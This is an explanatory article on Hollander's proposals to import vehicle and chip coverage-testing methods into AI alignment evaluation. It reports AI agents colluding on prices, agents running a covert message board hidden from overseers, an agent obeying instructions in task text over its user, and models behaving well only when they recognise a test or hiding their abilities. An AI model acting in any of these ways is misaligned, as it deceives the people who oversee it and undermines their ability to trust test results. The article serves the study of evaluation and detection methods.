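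The tester revises the map during testing. If an agent colludes with a competitor on prices in one or two runs, the tester varies those runs to see how far the problem extends. The tester may then split "profit" into short-term and long-term profit, or add a dimension for coordination between agents. As with any list of buckets, scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable.

Hollander describes the post as "a methodology import argument, not a result". He is fairly confident about the method for vehicles and chips, but says he is reasoning by analogy when he applies it to alignment.

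### Missing dimensions and missing checks

Foretellix's post describes the growing number of dimensions as perhaps the hardest problem. An AI chief executive could run any kind of business with any strategy, so the tester has no fixed set of dimensions to cross. Hollander suggests building a separate map for each kind of business, organising the map by type of harm, or sampling businesses at random. The first option may be too much work, and he doesn't present any of them as a solution.

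Checks for failure are also hard to write for language-model agents. In cart-pole, the check only has to test whether the pole has tilted past 12°. An agent acting as a chief executive may legitimately keep some things confidential, so the check needs a threshold for hiding too much, and one rule may override another. In the POLARIS results, the choice of automatic judge changed which method appeared to draw more harmful replies from the model Llama-2. One judge counted 11,055 harmful replies to the rival automated method's requests and 1,678 to those from POLARIS, while another counted 20 and 832 for the same two sets.

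Two incidents at OpenAI show both problems. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) describes agents that ran a covert message board inside an internal software repository from early May until July. No existing check would have found it, and the post proposes communication between agents as a new dimension. In the other incident, which Hollander also discusses in Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a user told an agent to post its results only to a workplace chat, but the task's text included an instruction to post them to GitHub, and the agent did. A map that crossed the sources of conflicting instructions would have had a bucket for this. Hollander wants testers to report untested buckets as remaining risk.

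A reader of the first post objected that coverage is largely unnecessary if developers succeed in giving a model good character, since experience doesn't make a chief executive more ethical. Hollander replied that the tests are meant to show where the character training worked and where it failed. An instruction to be good includes nothing explicit about price collusion, so in his view a developer who relies on character has more situations left to explore.

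### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a cart-pole agent, a language model may be able to behave differently because someone is testing it. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on observed behaviour.

If such a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it could pass in all 375 buckets and score 100% coverage with no failures, making the whole map misleading. The 3/n bound on the failure rate wouldn't apply either, because the tests would differ from ordinary use in a way that changed the model's behaviour. Hollander accepts that coverage helps less here. He compares the problem to computer security, where an average failure rate means little because an attacker can pick the worst case every time.

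His partial remedy is to randomise details that might reveal a test, such as the timing of prompts and the configuration of the computer. He expects that tests will have to keep getting more realistic as models get better at recognising them. Randomising also doesn't help with a model that hides its abilities whether or not it suspects a test.

In reply to *When is misalignment just a bug?*, another reader argued that past a certain level of capability, the only dimension that matters against an adversarial model is whether it is being evaluated, and no evaluation can vary that. Hollander agreed that covering a finished model's behaviour isn't enough against a fully formed adversary, but answered that "being evaluated" consists of many cues, and that testers can measure how easily generated tests can be told apart from real use. For example, if a classifier sorts the two correctly 90% of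 the time, it is using cues that the model could also use. A classifier that does no better than chance is more reassuring, but the model might still detect cues that the classifier didn't.

Hollander also proposed testing saved versions from throughout training on pairs of situations that differ only in signs of oversight. Suppose an early version cuts corners in 4% of runs, with or without those signs, and a later version does so in 1% of runs with them and 6% of runs without them. The average has fallen from 4% to 3.5%, but the gap suggests that the model has learned to behave differently when watched. The gap could still be an innocent effect of training, as with the medical agent. Hollander adds that the method works only if deception develops gradually and the early versions can't already recognise the comparison as a test.
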